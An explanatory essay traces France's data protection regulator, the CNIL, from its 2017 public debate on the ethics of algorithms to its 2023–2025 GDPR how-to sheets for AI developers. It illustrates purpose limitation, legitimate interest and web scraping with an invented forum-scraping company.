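# The CNIL and artificial intelligence: from the 2017 ethics debate to GDPR guidance for developers

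## The 2017 public debate and the report it produced

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection regulator. Parliament created it as an independent authority by a law of 6 January 1978. It gives opinions, monitors the files that companies and public bodies keep on people, and can punish those who break the rules. When the Assemblée nationale (2021) heard its officials, the CNIL had 18 commissioners, four of them members of parliament, and 215 staff. The 1978 law, "Informatique et Libertés" ("computing and freedoms"), grew out of a scandal. In March 1974, *Le Monde* reported on SAFARI, a government project to link the files that different administrations held on individuals (Bertaud du Chazaud and Delisle).

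Since May 2018 the CNIL has also applied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which carries over the main principles of the 1978 law. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Its main duties fall on the data controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A controller may collect personal data only for a defined, explicit and legitimate purpose (purpose limitation), use only the data needed for that purpose (data minimisation), and keep them only as long as the purpose requires. With certain exceptions, decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone may not be fully automated.

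Through the Digital Republic Act of October 2016, parliament asked the CNIL to lead a reflection on the ethical and social questions raised by digital technology, including those outside data protection law. The CNIL chose algorithms and AI as its first subject. According to the CNIL's minutes, *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017), its president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, explained the choice at the launch on 23 January 2017 by describing algorithms as central to digital life in every sector, full of promise, and frightening to the French. Algorithms had also been in the news after the state's university-admissions software, Admission post-bac (APB), caused an outcry by using a lottery for some oversubscribed courses.

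### A debate in place of a committee

The CNIL chose not to copy France's existing model for official ethical reflection, the national bioethics committee founded in 1983. In her preface to the report that came out of the debate, Falque-Pierrotin acknowledged that many people had questioned the CNIL's new role, and wrote that the CNIL could claim no monopoly on digital ethics. Writing on the CNIL's behalf, Demiaux and Si Abdallah (2017) also argued in *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* ("How can humans keep the upper hand?") that no single committee could bring together enough knowledge of health, education, marketing, culture and security.

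The CNIL invited any organisation to hold an event and send in an account of it. Sixty partners responded, including the insurers' federation, the culture ministry, an education league and two unions of managers. Between March and October 2017 they held 45 events, 27 in Paris, 14 elsewhere in France and four across the Atlantic, and about 3,000 people attended. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2017) contributed a paper on employment. The CNIL then wrote the synthesis, and Demiaux and Si Abdallah admitted that this inevitably meant making choices.

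The partners had selected themselves, and most of the speakers at their events were experts. To hear from ordinary citizens, the CNIL held a day of discussion in Montpellier on 14 October with 37 people recruited through a call for applications. They worked through cases on medicine, recruitment, personalised content and education, drew up recommendations and voted on them. Some 95% wanted humans to keep control over the development of algorithms. State regulation to find biases and prevent abuses had the support of 97%, and 84% supported an independent body that would test algorithms as medicines are tested before sale. Another recommendation, that employers who use an algorithm must tell applicants, was backed by 88%. Publishing source code was supported by 78%, although the panel thought that code alone would not explain a result. With only 37 voters, each vote counted for nearly three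 percentage points, and the participants were not a random sample because they had applied to take part.

The polling firm IFOP supplied a representative one. In January 2017 it questioned 1,001 adults for the CNIL: 83% had heard of algorithms, 52% did not know precisely what they were, and 80% thought them a massive presence in daily life. That supports a modest conclusion, that the French had noticed algorithms without understanding them. A union survey of 1,263 managers was more pointed, since 72% saw recruitment by algorithm as a threat. (How many of them called an ethics charter a priority is less clear: the 2017 report gives 71% in one place and 92% in another.)

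### Six issues

Demiaux and Si Abdallah covered only AI already in use, mainly machine learning, in which a system works out its own rules from examples. They left out general AI, citing the scepticism of leading researchers, and took their cases from applications such as recommendation engines, credit scoring and image recognition. They grouped the points the partners had raised into six issues.

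One concern was delegation. When a machine recommends a diagnosis or allocates a university place, people may hand over their responsibility along with the task. Critics of APB, the university admissions system, blamed the algorithm, although its lottery was a political choice made instead of selective admission or funding more places. Another concern was bias, especially unintended bias. In 2016, Amazon's free same-day delivery turned out to exclude predominantly black districts in several American cities. The company had used no racial data, but the districts its software rated unprofitable were the ones where banks had once refused loans.

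Personalisation raised concerns about what people hold in common. If everyone sees different news, public debate loses its shared ground, and insurance can pool risk only as long as nobody can predict too precisely who will fall ill. Another issue was the quality and relevance of data. An American authority had dismissed teachers based on software that rated each of them using data from a few dozen pupils at most, far too few to be statistically meaningful. A more philosophical issue, human identity, covered humanoid robots and whether "ethical algorithms" is more than a metaphor. The remaining issue, the conflict between AI's need for large amounts of data and laws that discourage large files, was closest to the CNIL's ordinary work.

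### Loyalty and vigilance

Demiaux and Si Abdallah described ethics as a scout for the law. They argued that when parliament asks an institution for ethical reflection, legislation is already in prospect. They proposed two founding principles.

*Loyauté*, or loyalty, means that an algorithm must not work against the interests of its users or of the community. The CNIL translated the word as "loyalty" in one version of its English press release, *How can humans keep the upper hand?*, and as "fairness" in the version dated 26 December 2017. The idea came from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, which had proposed it for online platforms in 2014. Under that proposal, a platform must rank or list content in good faith, without distorting the service for purposes unrelated to its users' interests. It must also use criteria that suit the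 service and tell users what they are. This went beyond the 1978 law, under which people had to ask for such information, and it also limited the platform's freedom to choose its criteria.

Demiaux and Si Abdallah wanted the principle of loyalty to apply to every algorithm, whether or not it used personal data. They asked, for example, whether a medical decision aid should be allowed to give much weight to the efficient use of hospital beds. They also broadened the interest at stake, which the Conseil d'État had conceived mainly in commercial terms, to include the interests of groups and of society at large. Data analysis creates such groups by combining traits, and their members may face discrimination as a group. Society has an interest in citizens encountering opinions other than their own.

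Demiaux and Si Abdallah acknowledged that the "loyalty of algorithms" is shorthand for the loyalty of the people who design and deploy them, and that a machine-learning system can discriminate through correlations unknown to those people, even when they act in good faith. They considered whether an algorithm could itself be loyal, but doubted that the idea made sense. They settled on a broader rule that a loyal algorithm should not create, reproduce or reinforce any discrimination, even without its designers' knowledge. This is much stricter than the Conseil d'État's 2014 call for honest conduct, because a developer cannot meet it just by promising to act honestly, and someone has to measure the algorithm's results.

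The second principle, vigilance, was a partial answer. It called on everyone in what Demiaux and Si Abdallah called the algorithmic chain, from the developer to the final user, to question the system regularly and through set procedures. A learning system may produce effects that nobody foresaw. Responsibility also becomes diffuse when different firms collect the data, train the model and deploy it, and users tend to assume the machine is infallible.

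They also proposed some engineering principles. They preferred making systems intelligible to publishing source code, which most people cannot read and which, in Google's case, would help websites game its rankings. They thought whoever deploys a system should state explicitly who is responsible for what. They were also willing to relax an old rule on human intervention. In 1981 the CNIL had rejected GAMIN, a health ministry project to identify children at psychosocial risk automatically, even though the ministry promised human review. Demiaux and Si Abdallah were not sure the CNIL would decide the same way in 2017, because society had grown so used to algorithms in serious matters. They reasoned that a real human check on every decision defeats much of the purpose of automation. People could instead periodically review a system's settings and its effects across many decisions, perhaps with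 an exception for medicine.

### Six recommendations, and who should carry them out

The practical part consists of six recommendations, addressed to public authorities, companies and citizens alike:

1. Train everyone in the algorithmic chain in ethics, including professional users and the public.
2. Make systems understandable, by strengthening existing rights and by giving people a team they can actually reach.
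3. Design systems so that they leave users free, for instance by letting pupils try out different choices on APB before committing themselves.
4. Set up a national platform for auditing algorithms.
5. Support research on ethical AI, and launch a national project with data that citizens retrieve from companies and donate.
6. Strengthen the ethics function inside companies, through committees, sector networks or codes of conduct.

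The audit platform was the most concrete of the report's recommendations. Other regulators that had no means of auditing were already asking the CNIL for help. Auditors do not always need to read a system's code, because they can test its results with invented profiles. It remained undecided whether public experts or accredited private firms should do the audits.

The same indecision appears throughout the list. Demiaux and Si Abdallah wrote that most of the recommendations could become binding law, voluntary practice or something in between, and that the CNIL meant to inform public decisions, not make them. This position was consistent with the CNIL's undertaking to report sixty partners' views faithfully, but less consistent with the votes in Montpellier, where 94% wanted the legislature to step in. It also left companies that wanted to do the right thing with very little to comply with.

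### Forty years of law, and its gaps

The 2017 report is most assertive about existing law. Demiaux and Si Abdallah wrote that people who argue over whether to regulate algorithms ignore the fact that French law has done so for some forty years. They had a good case. The Tricot commission, whose work led to the 1978 law, had already warned of discrimination and excessive trust in computers. The law itself limited the collection and storage of the personal data on which many algorithms run. It barred machines alone from making decisions with serious consequences for people, and it gave people a right to learn the logic behind an algorithm. Rules against discrimination and price-fixing also applied. The CNIL was still enforcing the law during the debate, and on 28 September it issued a formal notice over APB for several breaches, according to its *Bilan d'activité 2017*.

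The same pages also contain much of the evidence against the claim. Demiaux and Si Abdallah observed that both the 1978 law and the GDPR ban automated decisions but allow exceptions so wide that they leave the ban with little effect. Courts seemed to rely on the ban less often. After a change in 2004, a bank could refuse credit on the basis of a score, as long as the applicant could ask for a person to review the decision. People also struggled to use their rights against companies that knew far more than they did. The forty-year claim also suited the CNIL, because if the 1978 law already governed algorithms, the CNIL, which applied that law, was an obvious candidate to oversee AI.

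Demiaux and Si Abdallah then named two things that the law missed altogether. First, it covered an algorithm only if the algorithm used personal data. Stock-trading programs do not, and neither would a program that set the menus of every school canteen in the country by cost and nutritional value, though its scale could give it large social and economic effects. Second, the law protected individuals but did not directly protect groups. Political targeting may damage an election as a whole, and rules on consent restrain it only as a side effect. Slides from the French statistical society, SFdS (2018), set out these distinctions in a grid, with personal and non-personal data on one side, individual and collective effects on the other, and "Group privacy ?" among the entries.

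The CNIL's later guidance on data protection law could not close these gaps, because they lay outside that law. The widened principle of loyalty was meant to close them, but it had no legal force of its own.

### The question about data

Demiaux and Si Abdallah asked whether the promise of AI justified revising the balance struck by France's 1978 data protection law. AI uses a great deal of data, they wrote, and gives reason to keep it as long as possible. The law requires a controller to have a defined purpose, and therefore to collect little data and delete it in time.

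The report acknowledged that the rules allowed some flexibility. Stronger security, for example, might to some extent make up for longer storage. But it questioned whether this flexibility would be enough, using precision medicine as a test case. Precision medicine compares a patient with many similar people, so it benefits from having more patients and more facts about each one. That aim sets no clear limit on whether collection should include medical files, genomes, diet or housing, or on how many years back it should go. The police could reason the same way about suspects. The report also quoted an opposing view from Philippe Besse, a mathematician at the University of Toulouse, who thought France's national health database was already sufficient for the progress that the complexity of living things would allow. It left the matter open, saying that a much fuller inquiry was needed.

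Elsewhere, however, the report tended towards leaving the law unchanged. Its recommendation on research said that French and European legislation was open enough for ambitious work on AI, contrary to a common belief. The report favoured secure facilities where researchers run certified algorithms on data they never see directly. It also warned against accumulating data for its own sake, since a navigation app learns less from millions of cars on one road than from far fewer cars on many roads.

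The CNIL worded the question differently in different texts. In the French report, it asked whether AI justified revising the balance lawmakers had chosen. In the English release, it asked "to what extent" that balance should be renegotiated, which partly assumes that it should. In a French summary reproduced in the *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle*, by the Observatoire de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, it asked how to exploit AI's promise while protecting individual freedoms, which assumes that the balance should not be renegotiated. The CNIL gave developers a detailed answer only in its later how-to sheets.

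### Reception

Falque-Pierrotin presented the report on 15 December 2017 alongside Mounir Mahjoubi, the secretary of state for digital affairs, and Cédric Villani, a member of parliament whom the prime minister had asked to examine France's strategy on AI. The Observatoire de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne lists other French publications on AI from around that time, including a government strategy from March 2017, a parliamentary report from December 2017 and Villani's report from March 2018.

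The CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2018), which announced the English edition, stated that the report had contributed to Villani's mission. Villani's report, on the site AI for Humanity, made similar points. It found "blind spots" in the French law and the GDPR because both deal solely with personal data, and AI for Humanity also called for ethics by design and for opening the black box. It is hard to tell how much of this Villani took from the CNIL, since such ideas were already widespread. He differed from the CNIL in recommending an ethics committee for AI, a format it had thought too narrow for digital technology.

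The international conference of data protection commissioners had made AI one of its main subjects, and the CNIL hoped to take the discussion to the conference's meeting in Brussels in October 2018. The businesses and public bodies that the CNIL dealt with every day had a nearer deadline, because the GDPR would begin to apply in May. In April 2018, the CNIL's *Présentation du 38ème Rapport d'activité 2017 et des enjeux 2018* (2018) reported very strong demand for practical tools to help professionals master the new regulation.

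## Why the CNIL turned to practical guidance, 2018 to 2024

The GDPR changed what organisations wanted from the CNIL. Since May 2018, a data controller has had to work out for itself whether it complies and be able to prove it, so it wants to know how the regulator would judge its choices. It must also assess the risks of a sensitive project in advance and, in many cases, appoint a data protection officer to monitor its use of personal data.

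Marie-Laure Denis succeeded Falque-Pierrotin as president in 2019. In January 2024, when parliament was considering her for a second term, Denis (2024), in *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, compared the year the GDPR arrived with the year just ended:

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a data protection officer | 39,500 | 96,097 |
| Complaints | 11,077 | 16,109 |
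| Notifications of data breaches | 1,170 | 4,668 |
| Consultations of the CNIL's online answers | 299,058 | 2,235,888 |
| Sanctions | 11 | 42 |

Complaints grew by 45%, and use of the online answers grew more than sevenfold. Much of the rise came early. The CNIL (2020) counted 14,137 complaints in 2019, and by then people had opened 62,000 accounts on its online GDPR course. These figures cover every kind of data processing, so they help explain why the CNIL got used to writing guides, but not why it wrote them about AI.

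In 2023 the CNIL gave 102 opinions on draft laws and regulations, mostly about the public sector. Denis wanted her commissioners to spend somewhat less time on these and more on guidelines and recommendations, which give controllers legal certainty and reach private companies too. Her method was to consult, clarify and then inspect. The CNIL already used it for advertising cookies and mobile apps, and she hoped to extend it to other technologies.

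### AI cases before ChatGPT

After the 2017 report, the CNIL dealt with AI mainly case by case. The CNIL (2023) listed its earlier work on facial recognition and "augmented" cameras, whose software analyses images of public places, as well as a white paper on voice assistants and an opinion on a government project that selects targets for tax inspections.

With the cameras, the CNIL moved from individual cases to a general position, and it put a draft out to consultation in early 2022. The industry body ACN, in its *Consultation publique portant sur le Projet de Position de la CNIL* (2022), welcomed the CNIL's willingness to talk and the "channel of trust" it had opened with manufacturers. The digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net opposed the technology outright. Its *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) described how Marseille was trying to detect "abnormal" behaviour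 and how the town of Suresnes had let a company, XXII, train its algorithms on the local population. The Suresnes complaint was about developing a system, the stage that the how-to sheets would later address.

The CNIL published its final position in July 2022, setting out conditions for using the cameras. As Denis recalled, it also called on parliament to decide their limits, because they could affect the freedom to demonstrate, worship and speak. The CNIL had left the largest choices to lawmakers in 2017 too, but this time it also gave companies some rules to work with in the meantime.

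The CNIL also offered individual help to firms and public bodies. In 2021 it opened a "sandbox", in which CNIL lawyers and engineers spend six months advising each chosen project. The sandbox does not suspend any legal duty. Between 25 and 60 organisations applied to each call, far more than the CNIL could take, so it published what it had learned for the others to use.

On 5 April 2022 the CNIL published a set of web pages on AI, including a self-assessment guide that organisations could use to check their systems against the GDPR. ChatGPT was released to the public only at the end of that November, so it is very unlikely to have caused the turn to practical guidance, though it may have affected the pace and subject of the work. The CNIL's support for innovators began even earlier. A timeline in Vallet (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données*, dates its innovation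 laboratory, LINC, to 2016, before the public debate on algorithms began.

### A candidate to supervise AI

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and member states would need authorities to enforce it. On 30 August 2022 the Conseil d'État published a study, requested by the prime minister, on AI in public administration. It proposed making the CNIL France's national supervisor for AI, with more resources and a changed role. According to Denis, the idea was to make one body responsible for fundamental rights as well as for innovation and performance. The EDPB, which is made up of the EU's data protection regulators, had favoured a similar arrangement in June 2021, though its members had an obvious interest in the outcome.

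On 26 January 2023 the CNIL announced an AI department of five people, lawyers and specialist engineers. It sat within the technology and innovation directorate under Bertrand Pailhès, who had previously coordinated the national AI strategy. The CNIL gave it four tasks:

- to improve understanding of AI systems, inside the CNIL and outside;
- to build up expertise on privacy risks;
- to prepare for the AI Act;
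- to develop relations with researchers and companies.

The department would help the legal advice staff draft guidelines, and would assist with complaints and with corrective measures against organisations that broke the rules.

The CNIL wrote that the change echoed the Conseil d'État's study and consolidated work begun in 2017. In *French CNIL released an action plan for AI*, the law firm Hogan Lovells presented the department as confirming the CNIL's wish to take charge of AI. Denis openly argued for an important role for the CNIL in September 2023, in *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l'Assemblée nationale* (Denis, 2023), on the grounds that regulating AI and regulating data were closely bound together. She described AI as the latest generation of the data processing the CNIL had overseen since 1978, much as the 2017 report had claimed that the law had covered algorithms for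 forty years. Practical guidance would support the CNIL's bid for that role, but that does not prove that the CNIL wrote it for that reason.

In its January 2023 announcement, the CNIL also launched the work on training data that led to the how-to sheets. It said it did so because many public and private organisations wanted to build databases for training AI and had asked it whether certain uses were legal. To show how widely AI now affected people's lives, it mentioned voice assistants, job applications and tax fraud, but not ChatGPT, which was then two months old. It left questions about the trained models themselves, including how developers share and reuse them, for separate work.

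### The action plan of May 2023

Less than four months later, the scope had grown. *Artificial intelligence* (2023), an action plan the CNIL published on 16 May, opened with the recent news about generative AI "such as ChatGPT". The CNIL promised concrete recommendations on designing such systems, including how purpose limitation applies to large language models that have no single use, and who is responsible when different organisations collect the data, build the model and use it. ChatGPT had not prompted the work on training data, but generative AI quickly became its hardest case. The wider scope of the May plan is the clearest evidence in the record of ChatGPT's influence on the CNIL.

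The first of the plan's four parts was to understand how AI systems work and how they affect people. LINC and the new department would study topics including web scraping (the automated collection of content from websites), discrimination, new security risks and what happens to the information people type into chatbots.

The second was guidance. The CNIL wrote that many organisations had told it they were unsure how the GDPR applied to AI, especially to training generative models. It wanted to help them while also preparing for the AI Act.

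The third part was support for innovative companies. The CNIL would devote the 2023 sandbox to AI in public services, and it had begun advising suppliers of augmented cameras ahead of a trial at the 2024 Olympics. It also offered closer help to three promising digital companies, including Hugging Face, whose platform hosts open-source AI resources.

The fourth part was auditing and enforcement. The CNIL said that in 2023 it would check how organisations used augmented cameras and fraud-detection algorithms, and would investigate the complaints it had received about OpenAI. But its guidance was advancing faster than its means of checking compliance. The 2017 report had called for a national audit platform, yet the CNIL acknowledged that it still had to develop a tool for auditing AI systems, and in September 2023 Denis told members of parliament that auditing still needed money, expertise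 and a method.

At the same hearing, Denis said that the stage of identifying legal and ethical difficulties "seems to be over", and credited the 2017 report with setting out the principles. She argued that a legal and operational framework was now needed. Even if the EU adopted the AI Act by the end of 2023, she said, it would not apply before 2025 at best, and companies and citizens needed concrete answers before then. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, and one in five French people said they had used it.

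By the following spring, the CNIL was formally citing generative AI as a reason for its guidance. In its first recommendation on AI development, *Recommandation sur l'application du RGPD au développement des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* (2024), it wrote that many organisations had raised questions about the GDPR and AI, "in particular" since generative systems appeared. It had also cited organisations' questions in January 2023. This reason is convenient for a regulator, but it is plausible, and the camera consultation does show that companies were seeking out the CNIL before ChatGPT.

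*AI and Data Protection* describes the CNIL's AI action plan as a successor to its 2017 approach. The Observatoire IA Panthéon-Sorbonne's *The CNIL's Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence* connects the plan to the department created in January of the same year. Both papers therefore support the view that the change was gradual, although neither tests one cause against another.

### The complaints about ChatGPT

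In spring 2023 the Italian data protection regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT. Its concerns, according to CPO Magazine's *ChatGPT Racking Up Privacy Complaints in EU, Regulators Asked to Investigate*, were transparency about data and the protection of children. French complaints followed, and an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily identified the first two complainants as Zoe Vilain, of the campaign group Janus International, and David Libeau, a developer. Vilain said that nobody had asked her to accept terms of use or a privacy policy when she tried to open an account. Libeau complained about personal information he had found.

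The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that the CNIL had five complaints by the time it opened a procedure in April, including one from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, argued against a block and preferred rules that would hold innovation to "the principles we hold dear". Spain's regulator opened an investigation on its own initiative, and the EDPB set up a working group to coordinate the national authorities.

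Italy quickly obtained guarantees from OpenAI that people could exercise their rights, and its regulator let the service resume in April, according to La Tribune de l'Assurance's *IA générative et données personnelles* (2024). In France, the CNIL's AI specialist Félicien Vallet told an audience in June 2023 that the complaints had come in since the Italian action and that a procedure was under way (Vallet, 2023). The CNIL does not appear to have published a decision on the complaints since.

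Part of the difficulty was technical. Denis explained that investigators would have to examine the chat application, the training data and the underlying model separately, and that the model was the hardest of the three. Italy's regulator won commitments from one company about one service. A year later, the CNIL wrote non-binding recommendations for all developers, which did little for the people in France who had complained about ChatGPT.

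### Pressure to favour innovation

Barrot's remark shows what the government preferred a month before the action plan, but not that the CNIL acted on it. The most explicit pressure came in March 2024, when the government's Artificial Intelligence Commission published its strategy, summarised in English in *Our AI* (2024). The commission argued that France would miss the benefits of generative AI without better access to data. It recommended adding innovation to the CNIL's mandate, changing the composition of the CNIL's board and increasing its resources. It also wanted the CNIL to respond faster, and some prior authorisations for using health data to be abolished.

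The commission cannot have caused the turn to guidance, because the CNIL had already held a public consultation on its first sheets, which it adopted the next month. Some of the commission's criticism also concerned the wait for health research permits, which a sheet for AI developers does not shorten.

The CNIL publicly denied that there was a conflict. In June 2024 its *AI* (2024) presented the first recommendations as a way for professionals to reconcile innovation with people's rights. In February 2025, as France hosted an international AI summit, its *AI and GDPR* (2025) went further and stated that the GDPR "enables" innovative and responsible AI. The two bodies agreed on resources. They even partly agreed on the board, because Denis had said in January 2024 that it needed members who understood computing and members who could speak for companies and citizens.

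The government included an article on innovation and the CNIL's role in a bill to simplify economic life. After the Senate altered the article, Terlier and Bothorel (2025) moved to restore the government's wording with *Amendement n° CS224*, arguing that the AI Act already had its own system of oversight. Bothorel had earlier complained about ChatGPT. Under another amendment at the Assemblée nationale, the CNIL would adjust its opinions and sanctions to the limited means of small organisations, which spent a great deal on GDPR compliance.

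### Advice or enforcement

La Quadrature du Net made the opposite criticism during the Olympic camera trial, when it filed a complaint with the CNIL that also attacked the CNIL's own negligence. It argued that the trial was a way to gradually legalise surveillance that police were already using across France. From this point of view, the CNIL's support for the camera suppliers is hard to defend, because helping them comply makes the technology more acceptable, whereas an inspection might have stopped it. The CNIL's answer, as Denis told parliament, was that its enforcement aims less to punish organisations than to make them comply, which would mean that advice and sanctions serve the same purpose.

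The CNIL issued 42 sanctions in 2023, up from 11 in 2018, so enforcement does not appear to have shrunk. Of the 2023 sanctions, 24 came through a simplified procedure created in 2022 and were worth only €264,500 in total. Even without them, the number of sanctions rose from 11 to 18. From 2019 onwards, the CNIL imposed fines worth €594 million, including €510 million on very large technology companies.

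The number of investigations gives the critics more support. According to Denis, the CNIL had carried out between 300 and 400 a year since 2018 and expected to stay at that level. The CNIL's *Annual report* for 2025 gives 323, in a year when complaints reached a record 20,150, nearly twice the 2018 figure. Investigations therefore fell well behind complaints, although a shortage of staff could explain this as easily as a preference for advice. These totals do not separate AI from the rest of the CNIL's work, so they cannot show whether guidance for AI developers replaced action against them.

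Companies may also object that the CNIL imposes sanctions before it issues recommendations. The law firm Hogan Lovells subtitled its *Overview of the CNIL's deliberations in 2025* (2026) "when sanctions precede recommendations".

### The ethics mission after 2017

The CNIL kept the duty to reflect on ethics that parliament gave it in 2016. Denis told parliament that the CNIL fulfilled this duty through research articles and a yearly public event named "air", for *avenirs, innovations, révolutions* ("futures, innovations, revolutions"). This was a much smaller effort than the 45 events and the citizens' panel of 2017. The event contributed to the practical work at least once. In 2021 the CNIL used it to announce a working group on opening and sharing data, and in January 2023 the CNIL planned to prepare its tools for AI training databases in close collaboration with that group. By 2025, the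 event dealt with what happens to people's data after they die, according to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026).

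## What developers must settle before training a model

On 11 October 2023 the CNIL published eight draft how-to sheets on building training datasets and asked for comments. It received 43 replies by 15 December, according to the CNIL's *Summary of contributions* (2024). Companies, professional bodies and a consultancy sent 29 of them, and civil-society associations sent one. The CNIL published the final versions on 8 April 2024.

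A second consultation, on seven more drafts and a questionnaire about AI models, ran from 10 June to 1 October 2024 and drew 62 replies. The CNIL finished these sheets in stages in 2025, starting in February with advice on informing people and handling their requests. On 19 June, as *AI & GDPR* reported, it added the two most disputed sheets, on legitimate interest and web scraping. Sheets on data annotation, security and the legal status of trained models followed in July.

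The CNIL's guidance for developers covers the development phase, which means designing a system, assembling its dataset and training it. This includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, but not deployment, when people use the system. Some contributors objected that many firms adapt a ready-made model and deploy it immediately. The CNIL kept the division because development usually needs far more data, and because the two phases may involve different organisations and affect different people (those whose writing trains a chatbot are often not its users).

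### What "non-binding" means

Each sheet mixes law with advice. When the CNIL writes that a controller "must" do something, it is restating what it believes the GDPR requires. Its recommendations are ways of meeting those requirements. In *What is the scope of the AI how-to sheets?* (2024), the CNIL says developers may depart from a recommendation if they can justify their choice and take responsibility for it. It also suggests good practices that go beyond the law.

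A company does not break the law merely by ignoring a CNIL recommendation. But if the CNIL investigated, the company would have to justify its alternative to the regulator that wrote the recommendation, so it would be wise to have its reasons in writing.

Take an invented company, Causerie, which wants to train a general-purpose language model on posts from several hundred public French-language forums.

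### Purpose, role and legal basis

Causerie must define its purpose before it collects any data. A company that knows how customers will use its system can state that use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. In *AI system development* (2026), an overview of the sheets, the CNIL adapts the purpose limitation rule for such models and rejects some people's argument that it cannot work for them.

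The developer's stated purpose must include the type of system, such as a large language model or an image generator, and the functions and capabilities that are technically feasible. "The development and improvement of an AI system" is too broad, since almost any data could help with that. Causerie could write that it is training a large language model to draft, summarise and translate French text and to answer questions. As good practice, it could add the capabilities that carry most risk, the functions it has excluded by design and the conditions of use. For instance, it might say that the model will not compile profiles of private individuals and that customers can reach it only through a paid online service.

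Some contributors found these criteria too loose to support data minimisation, while others found them too strict because nobody can predict every use of a general-purpose model. The first group seems to have the stronger argument. Causerie's statement would exclude photographs but almost no French forum posts, so most of the limits on data have to come from later steps.

Next, Causerie must establish its role. It decides why to use the posts and which ones to select, so it is the data controller. The CNIL gives a very similar example of a chatbot provider that trains its model on public internet data. If Causerie hired a firm to scrape the forums on detailed instructions, that firm would be a processor, which acts on a controller's behalf, and the two would need a contract. A partner that helped decide the purpose and the methods would be a joint controller. The forums' hosts may be responsible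 for putting the posts online, but not for what Causerie does with them.

The company also needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases. Consent often suits a developer that collects data directly from people who can refuse without losing anything. Causerie has no contact with the forums' members, and many post under pseudonyms, so it could hardly ask them all for consent. Public bodies can often rely on a public-interest task set out in law. A private company in Causerie's position will usually rely on legitimate interest.

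### The three-part test for legitimate interest

In *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the CNIL sets out three conditions, and Causerie has to meet all of them.

1. The interest must be legitimate, which means lawful, clearly defined and real rather than speculative. A commercial interest can qualify. Causerie should say that its interest is commercial and that it is building the model for outside customers.
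2. The processing must be necessary. Causerie must check that it could not achieve the same result in a less intrusive way, for example with anonymised text or fewer posts.
3. The effect on people must not be disproportionate. Causerie has to weigh the expected benefits against the harm, case by case.

The third condition is the hardest. In its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), which answers the second consultation, the CNIL writes that a purely commercial interest benefiting one company weighs less than an interest that society shares. A vague interest also weighs less than a precise one. Against its own interest, Causerie must weigh the risk that its model will repeat a member's personal details and the difficulty of removing anyone's data from a model after training. The CNIL's sheet on scraping, *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), adds that people who feel watched may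 censor what they write online.

Causerie must also ask what the members could reasonably expect. The CNIL accepts that people may know others can collect and reuse their public posts, but says they cannot expect this everywhere and for every kind of post. Relevant factors include the type of site, its restrictions and the person's relationship with the company.

In one of the CNIL's examples, the developer of an image generator fails because it scrapes indiscriminately, including from pornographic sites, takes no precautions against memorisation and describes its purpose only as "the provision of new services". In another, a social network generally passes when it trains a search assistant on public posts from its own forum, puts a notice on the homepage and offers an easy way to opt out beforehand. Causerie cannot do the same because it does not own the homepage where the notice would appear.

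Another example that passes is closer to Causerie's plan. A developer trains a text model on freely accessible sources, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and names its sources in its privacy policy. But the authors in this example have "manifestly" made their content public. When the CNIL revised its scraping advice, it dropped that condition as possibly too restrictive, because a developer would have to analyse what each author intended. If Causerie relied on this example, it might be unable to show that it meets the same standard.

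### Scraping the forums

In the CNIL's view, the GDPR does not prohibit scraping as such, but a developer must take certain precautions. Two of these involve robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that automated programs should avoid, and CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to keep such programs out.

| Measure | Status according to the CNIL | What Causerie does |
|---|---|---|
| Decide in advance which data to collect | Mandatory | Takes thread titles and posts, but no member profiles |
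| Filter out unneeded data, or exclude sites where filters fail | Mandatory | Filters out phone numbers and skips forums for teenagers |
| Delete irrelevant data that slip through | Mandatory, immediately | Removes signatures and addresses when it finds them |
| Respect robots.txt and CAPTCHAs | Mandatory | Drops every forum that uses them to refuse scraping |
| Keep a list of especially sensitive sites to avoid | Additional safeguard | Leaves out health forums by default |
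| Respect terms of use that forbid scraping | Additional safeguard | Reads the terms and drops those forums too |
| Collect only what anyone can read without an account | Additional safeguard | Never logs in |
| Publicise the collection | Additional safeguard | Asks forum hosts to display a notice |
| Let people object beforehand without giving reasons | Additional safeguard | Opens an online form well before training |
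| Anonymise or pseudonymise at once | Additional safeguard | Replaces usernames with random codes |

The additional safeguards are not compulsory in themselves, but a developer may need some of them to pass the balancing test. Advance objection goes further than the ordinary GDPR right to object, which requires a person to give grounds relating to their own situation. A forum member could send Causerie their username and the forum's name, and Causerie would skip their posts there.

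The CNIL's position on terms of use is not entirely consistent. It treats compliance as a recommendation unless the terms bind the developer by contract, but its overview lists terms of use among the restrictions that put scraping outside people's reasonable expectations. Causerie would take a considerable risk by scraping a forum whose terms prohibited it.

The GDPR bans the use of sensitive data, such as facts about health or political opinions, unless a listed exception applies. Causerie can avoid health forums, but somebody on a gardening forum will mention their cancer. The CNIL does not consider processing such incidental data illegal if the developer has tried to exclude irrelevant sensitive data and deletes what it finds, as far as possible. It bases this on a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. Several contributors objected that the court had considered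 search engines' role in informing the public, which AI developers do not share. The CNIL kept its interpretation, although European regulators disagreed on the point.

### Reusing, trimming and keeping data

Suppose that Causerie also downloads an open archive of old forum posts. It must not use a dataset that is manifestly unlawful, such as one from a data leak. The CNIL recommends that it make and document four checks:

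- the archive's description names its source;
- the archive does not manifestly result from a crime, and no court or authority has ordered its removal or banned its use;
- the documentation leaves no glaring doubt that its makers collected the data lawfully;
- it contains no sensitive data or data about offences, or Causerie has carried out extra checks on them.

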